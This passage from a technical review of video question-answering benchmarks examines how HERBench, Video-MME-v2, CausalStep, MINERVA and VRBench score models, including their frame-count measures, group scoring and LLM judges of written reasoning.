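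The filter keeps questions that two of the four models answered correctly, and it can't detect a cue that only a stronger model would use. In their audit of 115 benchmarks, Song and colleagues gave Qwen3-VL-8B a sample of 300 HERBench questions without video, and it got 47% right. In Ben-Ami and colleagues' own run, the same model scored only 38.3% with 16 frames. The two runs must differ in their questions, prompts or scoring, so comparisons are safest within one study, but the 47% score still suggests that many answers can be guessed without video.

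Experts also checked 15% of the questions and rejected 17.8% of those because they needed fewer than three frames, had more than one possible answer or had cards that gave each other away. If the unchecked questions are flawed at the same rate and nobody fixed them, about 15% of the benchmark has one of these defects.

### A question about something that never happened

One of the 12 tasks, "False Action Memory", asks which of five actions never occurs in a video. Suppose a kitchen recording comes with these options:

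- cutting the bread
- washing the pan
- stirring the soup
- drying the glass
- filling the pan

The first four actions happened, according to a human-checked log of events. To make the false option, the team takes an object from the video (the pan) and pairs it with an action from other videos. "Filling the pan" is therefore plausible, and a single frame of the pan under the tap would fit both washing and filling.

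No frame can show that the cook never filled the pan. To be certain of that answer, a model has to find the other four actions, which may be minutes apart, and rule them out. A model that finds only some of them can still guess among the remaining options, and will be right 25% of the time after finding one, 33% after two, and 50% after three.

### The Minimum Required Frame-Set

Ben-Ami and colleagues wanted to check that their questions really need more evidence than those of other benchmarks. Their measure, the Minimum Required Frame-Set (MRFS), is the smallest number of frames with which a model answers a question correctly:

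MRFS = min { k ∈ {1, …, x} : f(q, Fₖ) = y }, provided that f(q, ∅) ≠ y

Here f is the model, q the question and y the correct answer. A frame selector ranks the frames by how well they suit the question, and Fₖ is the first k frames of that ranking. The budget x is 16. The condition at the end excludes questions that the model answers correctly with no frames.

The team uses bisection, which halves the range of k each time, instead of trying every k from 1 to 16. Suppose a model is wrong with no frames and right with 16. With 8 frames the model is wrong, so the MRFS must be higher. The team then tries 12 (right), 10 (wrong) and 11 (right), so the MRFS is 11. This takes six runs instead of 17.

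The standard setting uses Qwen2.5-VL as the model and AKS, the selector that balances relevance against coverage, for the ranking. The team repeated the measurement on four benchmarks with three other models:

| Benchmark | Qwen2.5-VL | LLaVA-OneVision-1.5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NExT-QA | 2.61 | 3.45 | 3.81 | 3.85 |
| MVBench | 3.52 | 3.69 | 3.92 | 4.09 |
| LongVideoBench | 4.07 | 4.50 | 4.57 | 4.92 |
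| MINERVA | 5.14 | – | – | – |
| Video-MME | 5.31 | – | – | – |
| HERBench | 5.49 | 5.67 | 5.68 | 5.81 |

HERBench has the highest average in every column, and the order of the four benchmarks never changes. Its lead over Video-MME is only 0.18 frames, though, while its own average varies by up to 0.32 frames when the model changes. Ben-Ami and colleagues didn't repeat the Video-MME measurement with other models. Their project page puts earlier datasets at 2.6 to 4.2 frames, a range that excludes both Video-MME and MINERVA.

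Video-MME's design did not require three separate cues per question, and Ok and Lee's audit found that many of its questions can be answered without any frames. If Video-MME's MRFS is nearly as high as HERBench's, MRFS must depend on something besides the number of cues.

### What else raises the MRFS

The MRFS depends on how the selector ranks the frames. If a question needs one frame and the selector ranks that frame seventh, the MRFS is seven. If it needs three frames and they rank second, fifth and ninth, the MRFS is nine. A question about one hard-to-find moment in a long video can therefore score as high as a question that combines many moments, which may be why Video-MME scores so high.

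**Unsolved questions.** A question that the model gets wrong with all 16 frames has no MRFS and is left out of the average. Qwen2.5-VL-7B got 35.9% of HERBench's questions right with 16 frames, so nearly two thirds of the benchmark doesn't count towards the 5.49 average. This may explain why GPT-4o, a stronger model, seems to need more frames than Qwen2.5-VL on all four benchmarks. It solves some harder questions that Qwen2.5-VL misses, which probably need more evidence.

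If Qwen2.5-VL-7B knows the answer to a share p of the questions and guesses the rest with a 20% chance of being right, its accuracy is p + 0.2 × (1 − p). Setting this equal to its actual accuracy of 0.359 gives a p of about 0.20. Lucky guesses would then account for the other 16 percentage points, nearly half of its correct answers.

Lucky guesses push the average MRFS up. A model that learned nothing from the frames and made a fresh one-in-five guess every time their number changed would average about 4.5 if every number were tried from one upward. That is above MVBench's 3.52. With ordinary bisection the average would be 13, because each wrong guess sends the search towards higher numbers. Real models repeat their answers more often, so the effect on them is smaller, but it is largest where a model does badly.

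Shot ordering, in which a model puts four scenes from a trailer in order, has the highest MRFS of the 12 tasks, at 9.05. But Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored only 14.6% on it with evenly spaced frames, which is below chance, so the 9.05 is an average over a small group of questions that the model may have answered correctly by accident.

Across ten benchmarks, accuracy tended to be lower where MRFS was higher. Ben-Ami and colleagues interpret this to mean that models reason less well when questions require more pieces of evidence. Some of the pattern could come from the measure itself, since a model that guesses more will have both lower accuracy and a higher MRFS.

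The averages also don't show that every question needs three frames. The task of counting people who cross part of the picture has a mean MRFS of 3.11, which could come from some questions that need five or ten frames and others that need one or two.

### What 13 models scored

Ben-Ami and colleagues gave 13 models 16 evenly spaced frames from each video, or about one every 25 seconds. Ovis-2.5-9B, an open model, scored highest at 42.1%, and Llama 4 Scout scored lowest at 31.4%. GPT-4.1 scored 39.4% and Gemini 2.5 Flash 40.3%. Size helped little, since the 72-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-VL beat the 7-billion version by only 3.8 points.

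The averages for the 12 tasks differ much more than the models do. People answered 20 questions per task and could search the whole video:

| Group | Task | 13 models, average | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time and order | Put four shots in order | 23.1% | 91.7% |
| | Compare how long people stay in view | 31.9% | 88.3% |
| | Pick the right order of five actions | 25.5% | 86.7% |
| Tracking one person | Who is with the person? | 74.5% | 95.8% |
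| | What does someone near the person look like? | 66.3% | 95.0% |
| | Which way does the person come or go? | 59.7% | 92.5% |
| Checking the whole video | Which action never happens? | 28.4% | 84.2% |
| | Which scene descriptions are true, and in what order? | 35.2% | 84.2% |
| | Which object does nobody use? | 40.9% | 87.5% |
| Combining and counting | Which of the described people appear? | 23.2% | 85.8% |
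| | How often does an action happen? | 23.0% | 84.2% |
| | How many people cross an area? | 32.7% | 90.0% |

The models averaged 66.8% on the three tracking tasks and 29.3% on the other nine. All 12 tasks are supposed to need at least three cues. Either combining cues about one person is much easier than combining other cues, or many tracking questions need only one good frame. The second explanation seems more likely, because clothes like the yellow raincoat usually stay in view.

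People found the tracking tasks easiest too, but their lead over the models was far smaller there than on the other tasks.

The tracking tasks make up 17% of the questions but a quarter of the overall score, because the published total gives the four groups equal weight. Counting every question equally would lower the 13-model average from 38.2% to about 35.7%.

### When a score is far below chance

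Ovis-2.5-9B, the best model overall, scored 0.1% on shot ordering, or about two right answers out of 2,123. Random guessing would get about 425 right. Qwen3-VL-8B scored 2.2% and Llama 4 Scout 6.2%, while InternVL3.5-14B scored 43.9%.

Ben-Ami and colleagues cite these low scores as evidence of a clear inability to combine scattered information. But a model that can't combine information should still score about 20% by guessing. A model that is wrong almost every time must have some habit that steers it away from the correct option, unless the scoring program failed to read its answers. For example, it might always choose the order in which the question lists the shots, which would always be wrong if the question always shuffles them. A habit of picking one letter would explain the scores only if that letter were almost never correct in this task.

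The effect on the overall ranking is small, because random guessing on shot ordering would have raised Ovis's total from 42.1% to about 43.8%.

### Missing the evidence or failing to combine it

With one frame every 25 seconds, a model may never receive the evidence. Missing the frames that hold it is a retrieval failure, and having them without combining them is a fusion failure. To tell the two apart, Ben-Ami and colleagues changed how they chose the frames. They ran three models on 1,200 questions, 100 from each task, always with the same number of frames:

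| Model | Uniform sampling | Top-K selection | BOLT | AKS | Oracle frames |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3.5-14B | 42.7% | 42.1% | 41.1% | 42.7% | 47.8% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 37.7% | 37.9% | 38.4% | 36.2% | 41.0% |
| Ovis-2.5-9B | 43.1% | 41.6% | 42.1% | 42.6% | 47.9% |

The selectors made almost no difference. Oracle frames, which were known to contain the evidence, raised scores by 3 to 5 points over uniform sampling, with a few irrelevant frames added to fill the budget. People who saw only oracle frames answered 95.7% of 2,160 questions correctly, so these frames nearly always held enough information.

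For InternVL3.5-14B, the distance between uniform sampling and people is 53 points. Perfect retrieval closed 5 of them. The gain was concentrated in a few tasks, as these scores with uniform sampling and then with oracle frames show:

| Task | InternVL3.5-14B | Qwen3-VL-8B | Ovis-2.5-9B | People, oracle frames |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which action never happens? | 30 → 50% | 30 → 50% | 35 → 60% | 92.8% |
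| Which scene descriptions are true? | 23 → 37% | 50 → 61% | 65 → 68% | 94.8% |
| Put four shots in order | 41 → 53% | 0 → 3% | 0 → 4% | 93.8% |
| Which described people appear? | 34 → 27% | 16 → 24% | 35 → 40% | 95.4% |
| How often does an action happen? | 23 → 24% | 26 → 24% | 25 → 30% | 97.7% |

With 100 questions per task, a change of less than about ten points could be luck, but the jump on the false-action task is too large and too consistent for that. A model would score 50% if it recognized three of the four real actions and guessed between the two remaining options. Counting barely improved, so missing frames are probably not the main reason models fail at it.

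### Is the remaining gap all fusion?

Ben-Ami and colleagues attribute the remaining failures to fusion, but a model can also fail because it misreads single frames. Suppose a question has five answer options and needs three cues, and a model reads each cue correctly 80% of the time, with independent errors. It reads all three correctly 51% of the time and, if it guesses on the rest, scores 61%, even though it makes no errors in combining the cues. With four cues it would score 53%, and with four cues read at 70% accuracy, 39%.

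So a model can score in the 40s without any fusion failure. To isolate fusion failures, a tester could ask about each oracle frame separately and then about all of them together. A model that reads every frame correctly and still gets the full question wrong has failed at fusion.

*MINERVA* (Nagrani et al., 2025) examined models' written reasoning on complex video questions. Most errors came from finding the wrong moment in the video, followed by misperceiving what it showed, and fewer came from faulty logic. This suggests that some apparent fusion failures are perception errors. The result doesn't contradict the oracle-frame experiment, because MINERVA's questions differ from HERBench's and its models had to find the evidence themselves.

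### Which frame an answer depends on

The team's more direct evidence comes from removing oracle frames one at a time. The model first answers with all of them, and the team records the probability it gives to the option it chose. They then remove each frame in turn and measure how far the logarithm of that probability falls:

Δᵢ = log p(all frames) − log p(all frames except i)

A positive Δ means that frame i supported the model's answer. Negative values count as zero. Dividing each Δ by the sum of all of them gives the frame's share of the support. Here is an invented example with four frames, where the model gives its answer a probability of 0.60 when it has all four:

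| Frame removed | Probability of the same answer | Δ | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.69 | 58% |
| 2 | 0.40 | 0.41 | 34% |
| 3 | 0.55 | 0.09 | 7% |
| 4 | 0.65 | −0.08, counted as 0 | 0% |

The largest share, 58% here, measures how much the answer depends on one frame. In the three models tested, this share averaged about 50% for correct answers and often approached 80% for wrong ones. Ben-Ami and colleagues conclude that models make mistakes by relying too much on one frame.

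The pattern is real but may have another cause. The shares measure support for the model's own answer, and a wrong answer usually has little support in the evidence overall. If a model mistakes a kettle for a pan in one frame, that frame will be nearly the only one favoring the wrong option. The mistake would then cause the concentration, rather than result from it. Near-duplicate frames also distort the measure, because removing either one changes little while the other remains.

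### Newer models and more frames

The 13 models date from 2025 or earlier, and 16 frames is a small budget. Song and colleagues ran stronger models on samples of 300 HERBench questions with up to 600 frames:

| Model | 8 frames | 32 frames | 128 frames | 512 frames | 600 frames |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 53% | 56% | 64% | – | – |
| Claude Opus 5 | – | 58% | 63% | 63% | 65% |

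These scores are well above the earlier models' 31% to 42%, but the studies got different results for Qwen3-VL-8B, so only part of the rise is certain to come from better models. Claude Opus 5 gained 5 points between 32 and 128 frames and almost nothing beyond that. At the highest budget it typically received 360 frames, about one per second, so it should have had most of the evidence. It still scored 24 points below people, who got 88.8% with the full video on a different sample of questions.

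The audit also raises doubts about what the scores measure. Qwen3-VL-8B scored 47% with no video, 50% with one frame and 58% with 32 frames. Gemini 3.5 Flash kept 95% of its 32-frame score when all its frames came from one random tenth of the video. A tenth of an average HERBench video is about 40 seconds, while the evidence for an average question spans 101 seconds.

So most of the points Gemini earned can't have depended on combining evidence from across the video, though the questions it got wrong may still require that. Gemini also did slightly better with shuffled frames than with ordered ones. This is less of a problem for HERBench, because many of its tasks, such as counting, don't depend on order.

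Better frame selection has still helped little on HERBench. In *HiMu*, Ben-Ami, Serussi and colleagues (2026) tested a selector that splits a question into parts and joins them with operators such as "and" and "right after". With 16 frames, it raised seven models' scores by 4.4 to 7.1 points on Video-MME, but by only 0 to 3.2 points on a shorter version of HERBench with about 2,000 questions. On that version, four of the five competing selectors scored below uniform sampling. Randomly chosen frames scored 41.4%, compared with 41.7% for evenly spaced ones.

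*Preserving Short Visual Events for Video Question Answering* (2026) reports similar evidence. On 280 HERBench questions with equal token budgets, a method designed to keep brief events answered 98 correctly, compared with 92 for uniform sampling and 79 for adaptive selection. The six-question lead over uniform sampling could easily be due to chance.

### Checking that every piece of evidence is needed

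*EOV-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for long streaming videos, checks its questions more strictly. For questions meant to need several pieces of evidence, reviewers confirm that removing any one piece leaves the answer undetermined. This resembles HERBench's leave-one-out test, but it tests the question instead of the model, so the result doesn't depend on any model's ability.

The false-action question about the kitchen would pass because, without the frames that show the cook drying the glass, either "drying the glass" or "filling the pan" could be the action that never happened. The question about the woman in the yellow raincoat would fail if one frame of the meeting showed her coat, her backpack and the man with the dog, because a reviewer could then remove all the other frames without changing the answer.

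## Does a right final answer show that each step was followed?

A model can get a multi-hop question right without using all the evidence, because partial evidence may rule out some of the options. Suppose a model completes every step for 30% of a set of five-option questions. On the rest, it rules out three options and guesses between the last two. It scores 65%. More than half of its right answers come from unfinished reasoning, but they count the same as the others toward ordinary accuracy.

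Some newer benchmarks therefore include several linked questions about one video and score them together. Others score the model's written reasoning as well as its answer.

### Scoring four questions together

Fu, Yuan and colleagues (2026) built *Video-MME-v2*, a successor to Video-MME with 800 videos, averaging 10.4 minutes, and four questions about each. Nearly all questions have eight options, so random guessing would get about 12.5% right. The team removed questions that Gemini 3 Pro could answer from the text alone, which limits how much language priors can help.

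The questions have three levels. Level 1 covers finding and combining information, such as counting objects, where the order of the frames doesn't matter. Level 2 covers actions, order, change and cause. According to the annotators' guidelines, shuffling the frames should make many of these questions harder or impossible. Level 3 covers plots, social behaviour and physical reasoning. In one Level 3 video, which shows a shell game, the model has to identify where the ball is at the start, after the first swap and at the end.

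Each group of four questions tests either consistency or coherence. A consistency group tests one skill in several ways. For counting, the questions might cover the number of players in one frame, the kinds of action in one clip, how often an action occurs across clips, and the number of segments in the whole video. A coherence group follows a chain of reasoning. If a character fakes his death, for example, the questions cover the signs of death, the detail that doesn't fit, the purpose of the act and the final conclusion.

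A consistency group with N right answers scores (N/4)². In a coherence group, only the right answers before the first error count.

Suppose the questions are about the kitchen video:

1. Where does the cup stand at the start?
2. What comes to sit beside it?
3. Is the cup still whole at that point?
4. What most likely broke it?

If a model answers only questions 1, 2 and 4 correctly, its answers contradict each other, because they state that the cup was already broken when the cat sat down and then that the cat broke it. Its plain accuracy is 75%. If the answers are scored as a consistency group, they get (3/4)², or 0.5625. If they are scored as a coherence group, the fourth answer doesn't count, which leaves two correct answers.

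The paper gives no formula for turning those two answers into a score. The Video-MME project page describes the cut-off as working on top of the non-linear scoring, which implies (2/4)², or 0.25. Without the square, the score would be 0.5. This table uses the squared version:

| Questions answered correctly | Plain accuracy | Consistency group | Coherence group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 and 4 | 100% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
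| 1, 2 and 3 | 75% | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| 1, 2 and 4 | 75% | 0.56 | 0.25 |
| 2, 3 and 4 | 75% | 0.56 | 0 |

The published results leave some doubt about whether coherence scores are squared. Gemini 3 Pro scored 47.0 out of 100 on coherence groups. If it had a 66.1% chance of answering each question correctly, with independent errors, it would score about 30 with the square and 39 without. The questions get harder along each chain, which moves errors towards the end and raises the score, and right answers to linked questions may also cluster. But Qwen3.5-9B scored higher on coherence groups (21.2) than on consistency groups (16.7), which is surprising if the coherence rule has both a cut-off and a square.

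Group scoring greatly reduces the credit for guessing. A random guesser would score 12.5 out of 100 by plain accuracy, but 4.3 on consistency groups and 1.1 on squared coherence groups. The drawback is that a model scores zero on a coherence group if it gets the first question wrong, even if it didn't need that answer for the other three.

### What the group scores add

These are the main results. The first two scores are with sound or subtitles, and the last is the group score from the frames alone:

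| Model | Frames per video | Plain accuracy | Group score | Group score, frames only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | – | 94.9% | 90.7 | – |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1 per second | 66.1% | 49.4 | 38.2 |
| Seed-2.0-Pro | 1 per second | 60.5% | 43.3 | 35.2 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 per second | 61.1% | 42.5 | 32.9 |
| Qwen3.5-397B, thinking | 512 | 55.9% | 39.1 | 30.3 |
| GPT-5 | 50 | 55.6% | 37.0 | 26.4 |
| Qwen3.5-397B, thinking | 64 | 48.9% | 30.6 | 20.7 |

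Much of the gap between 66.1% and 49.4 comes from squaring each group's accuracy, although Fu, Yuan and colleagues interpret it as a sign that even the best models are inconsistent across related questions. If a model gets each question right with probability p, independently of the others, its expected score on consistency groups is p² + p(1 − p)/4. For p = 0.661, that is 49.3 points, and Gemini 3 Pro scored 50.8 on those groups. A model with the same accuracy that understood each video either completely or not at all would have scored 66.1.

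The team also divides the group score by plain accuracy and treats the ratio as a measure of robustness. It is 75% for Gemini 3 Pro and 40% for LLaVA-Video-7B. If errors were independent, the consistency rule would give 75% and 43%, so the ratio adds little to plain accuracy.

Errors on unrelated questions aren't always a sign of poor understanding. One Level 1 group asks for the colour of an assassin's cloak, the animal a monster resembles, the colour of another character's eyes and the weapons in a later fight. A model could easily see the cloak and miss the eyes. The group score is more informative for chains like the kitchen example, where one answer bears on the next.

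The models also received different numbers of frames. Sampling an average video at one frame per second gives about 620 frames, but GPT-5 received 50, spaced more than 12 seconds apart. Qwen3.5-397B gained 8.5 points when it was given 512 frames instead of 64, so GPT-5's place in the ranking may partly reflect how few frames it received. However, Qwen3.5-122B's score fell from 26.7 to 25.1 with the same increase.

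Gemini 3 Pro lost 11.2 points overall without sound, with losses of 20.8 points at Level 1, 4.6 at Level 2 and 10.4 at Level 3. Four of the seven Level 1 task types involve sound, so part of the loss there comes from the test's design. The small loss at Level 2 suggests that its questions about order and change depend mostly on the pictures.

The paper also argues that mistakes at the lower levels cause failures at the higher ones, citing the fall in scores from Level 1 to Level 3. Gemini 3 Pro's scores with sound fall from 64.0 to 50.0 and then 40.6. But people's scores fall too, from 94.8 to 87.9, which could mean that the higher-level questions are harder. Without sound, Gemini did slightly better at Level 2 (45.4) than at Level 1 (43.2).

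### Thinking modes and later scores

Several models can run in a "thinking" mode, writing out their reasoning before they answer. With 64 frames, this mode raised the group scores of six Qwen3.5 models by 4.9 to 6.1 points with subtitles and by 2.1 to 4.3 points without them. Written reasoning probably helps more when some of the evidence is already text.

The evidence that thinking hurts without subtitles is weaker. Qwen3-VL-8B gained 1.5 points with subtitles and lost 0.6 without, but a 0.6-point change over 800 groups could easily be chance. Kimi-VL-16B lost 3.3 points without subtitles, but it lost the same amount with them, so missing text doesn't explain the loss.

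The strongest models in these results date from 2025 and early 2026. *MeSD* (2026) reports later scores for a method of training models to combine several pieces of evidence. With 64 frames and no subtitles, its 7-billion-parameter model scored 12.7, against 7.9 for its baseline, Qwen2.5-VL-7B. Plain accuracy rose from 21.3% to 28.4%. However, Qwen2.5-VL-7B got 25.3% in the original Video-MME-v2 results, also with 64 frames and no subtitles, so more than half of the 7.1-point gain could depend on how the baseline was run.

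Readers should also check which score a report uses. The *videomme_v2* page of EvalScope, a toolkit for running benchmarks, lists plain accuracy as the main measure. A model with 60% accuracy might have a group score in the low 40s.

### Asking about one step at a time

*CausalStep* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) makes the model work through a chain of reasoning in order, whereas Video-MME-v2 checks the chain after the fact. The benchmark divides 100 videos, averaging about seven minutes, into segments that each show a distinct event. Its 1,852 questions have eight options each, and the wrong options represent typical errors, such as confusing the order of events or naming the wrong cause.

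The model first gets one segment and a question about what it shows. If it answers correctly, it gets the next segment, along with the previous segment and its own previous answer, and has to explain how the two segments are causally connected. It never sees segments beyond the current one. After an error, the chain of answers breaks and the model starts again with a descriptive question. Later answers in an unbroken chain count more toward the score.

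| | Videos finished without an error | Descriptive questions right | Causal questions right, current segment only |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 79% | 92.0% | 76.8% |
| o4-mini | 51% | 85.2% | 39.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 48% | 84.6% | 36.2% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 29% | 77.7% | 26.3% |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 7% | 67.1% | 15.2% |

Errors were concentrated in some of the videos. o4-mini had to restart 1.69 times per video on average, but it made no errors in 51% of videos, so it averaged about 3.4 restarts in each of the others. People averaged 0.74 restarts per video, or about 3.5 in each video where they made an error. People therefore made errors in far fewer videos, but in those videos they restarted about as often as o4-mini did in the videos where it made errors. Long videos may account for some of this concentration, since videos range from 2 to 51 segments.

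A question about how one event led to the next should be hard to answer without the first event, so a low score in the last column is partly what a good test would produce, though Li and colleagues interpret it as a weakness in causal reasoning. People's score of 76.8% is surprising, and it suggests that the effect alone often reveals the cause. For example, a man releasing a fish has probably caught it. If so, a model could complete some of these chains without connecting the segments.

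### Marking the written reasoning

A model can still guess on multiple-choice steps, so other benchmarks also examine how it explains its answer. Nagrani and colleagues wrote MINERVA's 1,515 questions by hand, on 223 videos that average 12 minutes. Each question has five options and a written solution of about 92 words, with an average of four timestamps. For a question about how many times the ball changed hands before a basket, the solution gives the time of the play and lists each pass.

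Gemini 2.5 Pro scored highest of the models, at 66.2%, while people scored 92.5%. Given only the question and options, four models scored between 18.9% and 23.0%, close to the 20% expected from guessing. Nagrani and colleagues also had people rate 400 explanations that three models gave for 200 of the questions. The raters judged whether each explanation used the right moment in the video, described it correctly, reasoned logically and included every necessary step. The explanations got their lowest marks for choosing the right moment.

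Yu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *VRBench*, did something similar with much longer videos. The benchmark has 960 of them, mostly stories and sports, averaging 1.6 hours. Its 8,243 questions come with 25,106 reasoning steps, about three per question, and each step has a start and end time. The model writes its reasoning, then chooses an answer. A language model, DeepSeek-V3, compares the reasoning with the reference steps and gives it a score out of 100:

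| Model | Right answers | Reasoning score |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Pro | 83.3% | 65.9 |
| GPT-4o | 81.2% | 56.1 |
| InternVideo2.5 | 75.6% | 28.3 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 66.9% | 56.6 |
| Kimi-VL, thinking | 61.7% | 62.0 |

The two columns use different scales, so GPT-4o's 25-point gap doesn't mean that a quarter of its answers were lucky. Comparing models is more informative. InternVideo2.5 chose the right answer more often than Kimi-VL but got less than half of Kimi-VL's reasoning score. It may have used shortcuts, or it may just write short explanations.

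Good intermediate steps don't guarantee a right final answer either. Among text-only models that received a written summary of the video, QwQ-32B had a higher reasoning score than Qwen2.5-72B (49.0 against 46.5) but fewer right answers (56.0% against 60.5%).

VRBench's reasoning score gives 40% of the weight to logical coherence, 40% to similarity to a reference, 10% to factual accuracy and 10% to clarity. A model that reaches the right answer by a valid route that differs from the reference can therefore lose points. Questions about predictions and hypothetical events may have no single correct chain of reasoning, so for these the judge ignores the reference and gives coherence 80% of the weight. A clear and coherent explanation built on false facts could then score 90 out of 100.

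### How reliable is the judge?

To check DeepSeek-V3 as a judge, Yu and colleagues had people mark the reasoning for 300 questions about 30 videos. They compared the ratings of each pair of models and calculated how often each model won, once using people's ratings and once using DeepSeek-V3's. The correlation between the two sets of win rates was above 0.8, where 1 would mean the same ranking. GPT-4o agreed with people slightly better but cost about ten times as much, while two Qwen2.5 models agreed poorly.

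This check supports using the judge to rank models, but not to decide whether a particular explanation is sound. The judge could score many explanations too high and many others too low and still rank the models correctly, because these errors can cancel out when averaged over hundreds of questions.

Nagrani and colleagues tested agreement on the ratings of the explanations themselves. Their judge was Gemini 2.0 Pro, which marked explanations with and without the reference solution:

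| Criterion | Average mark from people | Average mark from the judge, with reference | Correlation, with reference | Correlation, without reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right moment | 0.44 | 0.43 | 0.79 | 0.56 |
| Correct description | 0.63 | 0.48 | 0.59 | 0.45 |
| Sound logic | 0.77 | 0.85 | 0.17 | 0.21 |
| Nothing missing | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.24 | 0.07 |

With a reference, the judge was fairly good at checking whether an explanation used the right moment, but its marks for logic and completeness agreed only weakly with people's. This may be partly because most explanations got high marks on these two criteria, which left less variation to compare. Without the reference, the judge was also far too generous about timing, giving an average of 0.71 where people gave 0.44.

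Later work has used these marks on all four criteria. *Active Video Perception* (2025), which presents a system that looks for evidence in several rounds, reports better reasoning scores than its competitors, including for logic and completeness. Its gains in timing are more credible than its gains in logic and completeness, where the judge agreed only weakly with people. *VLX-VR* (2026), a more recent video reasoning model, also uses MINERVA as its main test because the written solutions let researchers compare a model's reasoning with the evidence.

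A model can also raise its reasoning score by fitting its explanations to the judge's criteria. When Nagrani and colleagues added the marking criteria to Gemini 2.0 Flash's prompt, its reasoning score rose from 0.65 to 0.75, and its accuracy rose from 51.2% to 53.5%, or about 34 more correct answers. The criteria may have helped the model reason, but some of the increase in its reasoning score could come from explanations that fit the criteria better.

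### Is the explanation how the model reached the answer?

Even a perfect judge would check only the explanation a model writes, and the model may have reached its answer another way. Nagrani and colleagues give examples of right answers with wrong explanations. One question is about the colours in which the aliens in a video speak. The model wrote that the video showed only Scrabble and had no aliens, then chose option E because it took that option to mean the question was mistaken. Option E was "green and red", the right answer.

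Another question asks how many cars drive past while a man first speaks. The model looked at a moment seven minutes too late but still gave the correct answer, 11. A judge with the reference solution can catch both cases because the explanations are plainly wrong. These are selected examples, so they don't show how often this happens.

A correct explanation that played no part in the answer is harder to detect. A model might choose "the cat" because cats often knock things over, then write a correct account of the cat approaching the cup, and the judge would give it full marks.

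There is some evidence that written reasoning affects answers. Gemini 2.0 Flash got 46.5% of MINERVA's questions right when it answered directly and 51.2% when it reasoned step by step first. If the model only added explanations after choosing its answers, asking for them shouldn't have helped. But it already did far better than chance without writing any steps, so it didn't need them for many questions.

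A more direct test is to change a step and see whether the answer changes. A tester could replace "the cat sat beside the cup" with "a child picked up the cup" in the model's written reasoning and have the model continue from there. If the final answer is still the cat, it probably didn't depend on that step. A tester could also remove the video frames that support a step, as Ben-Ami and colleagues did with HERBench's oracle frames.

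Group scoring uses only answers, so unfaithful explanations don't affect it. But it can't rule out shortcuts, since a model could answer all four kitchen questions correctly by using a different single frame for each.
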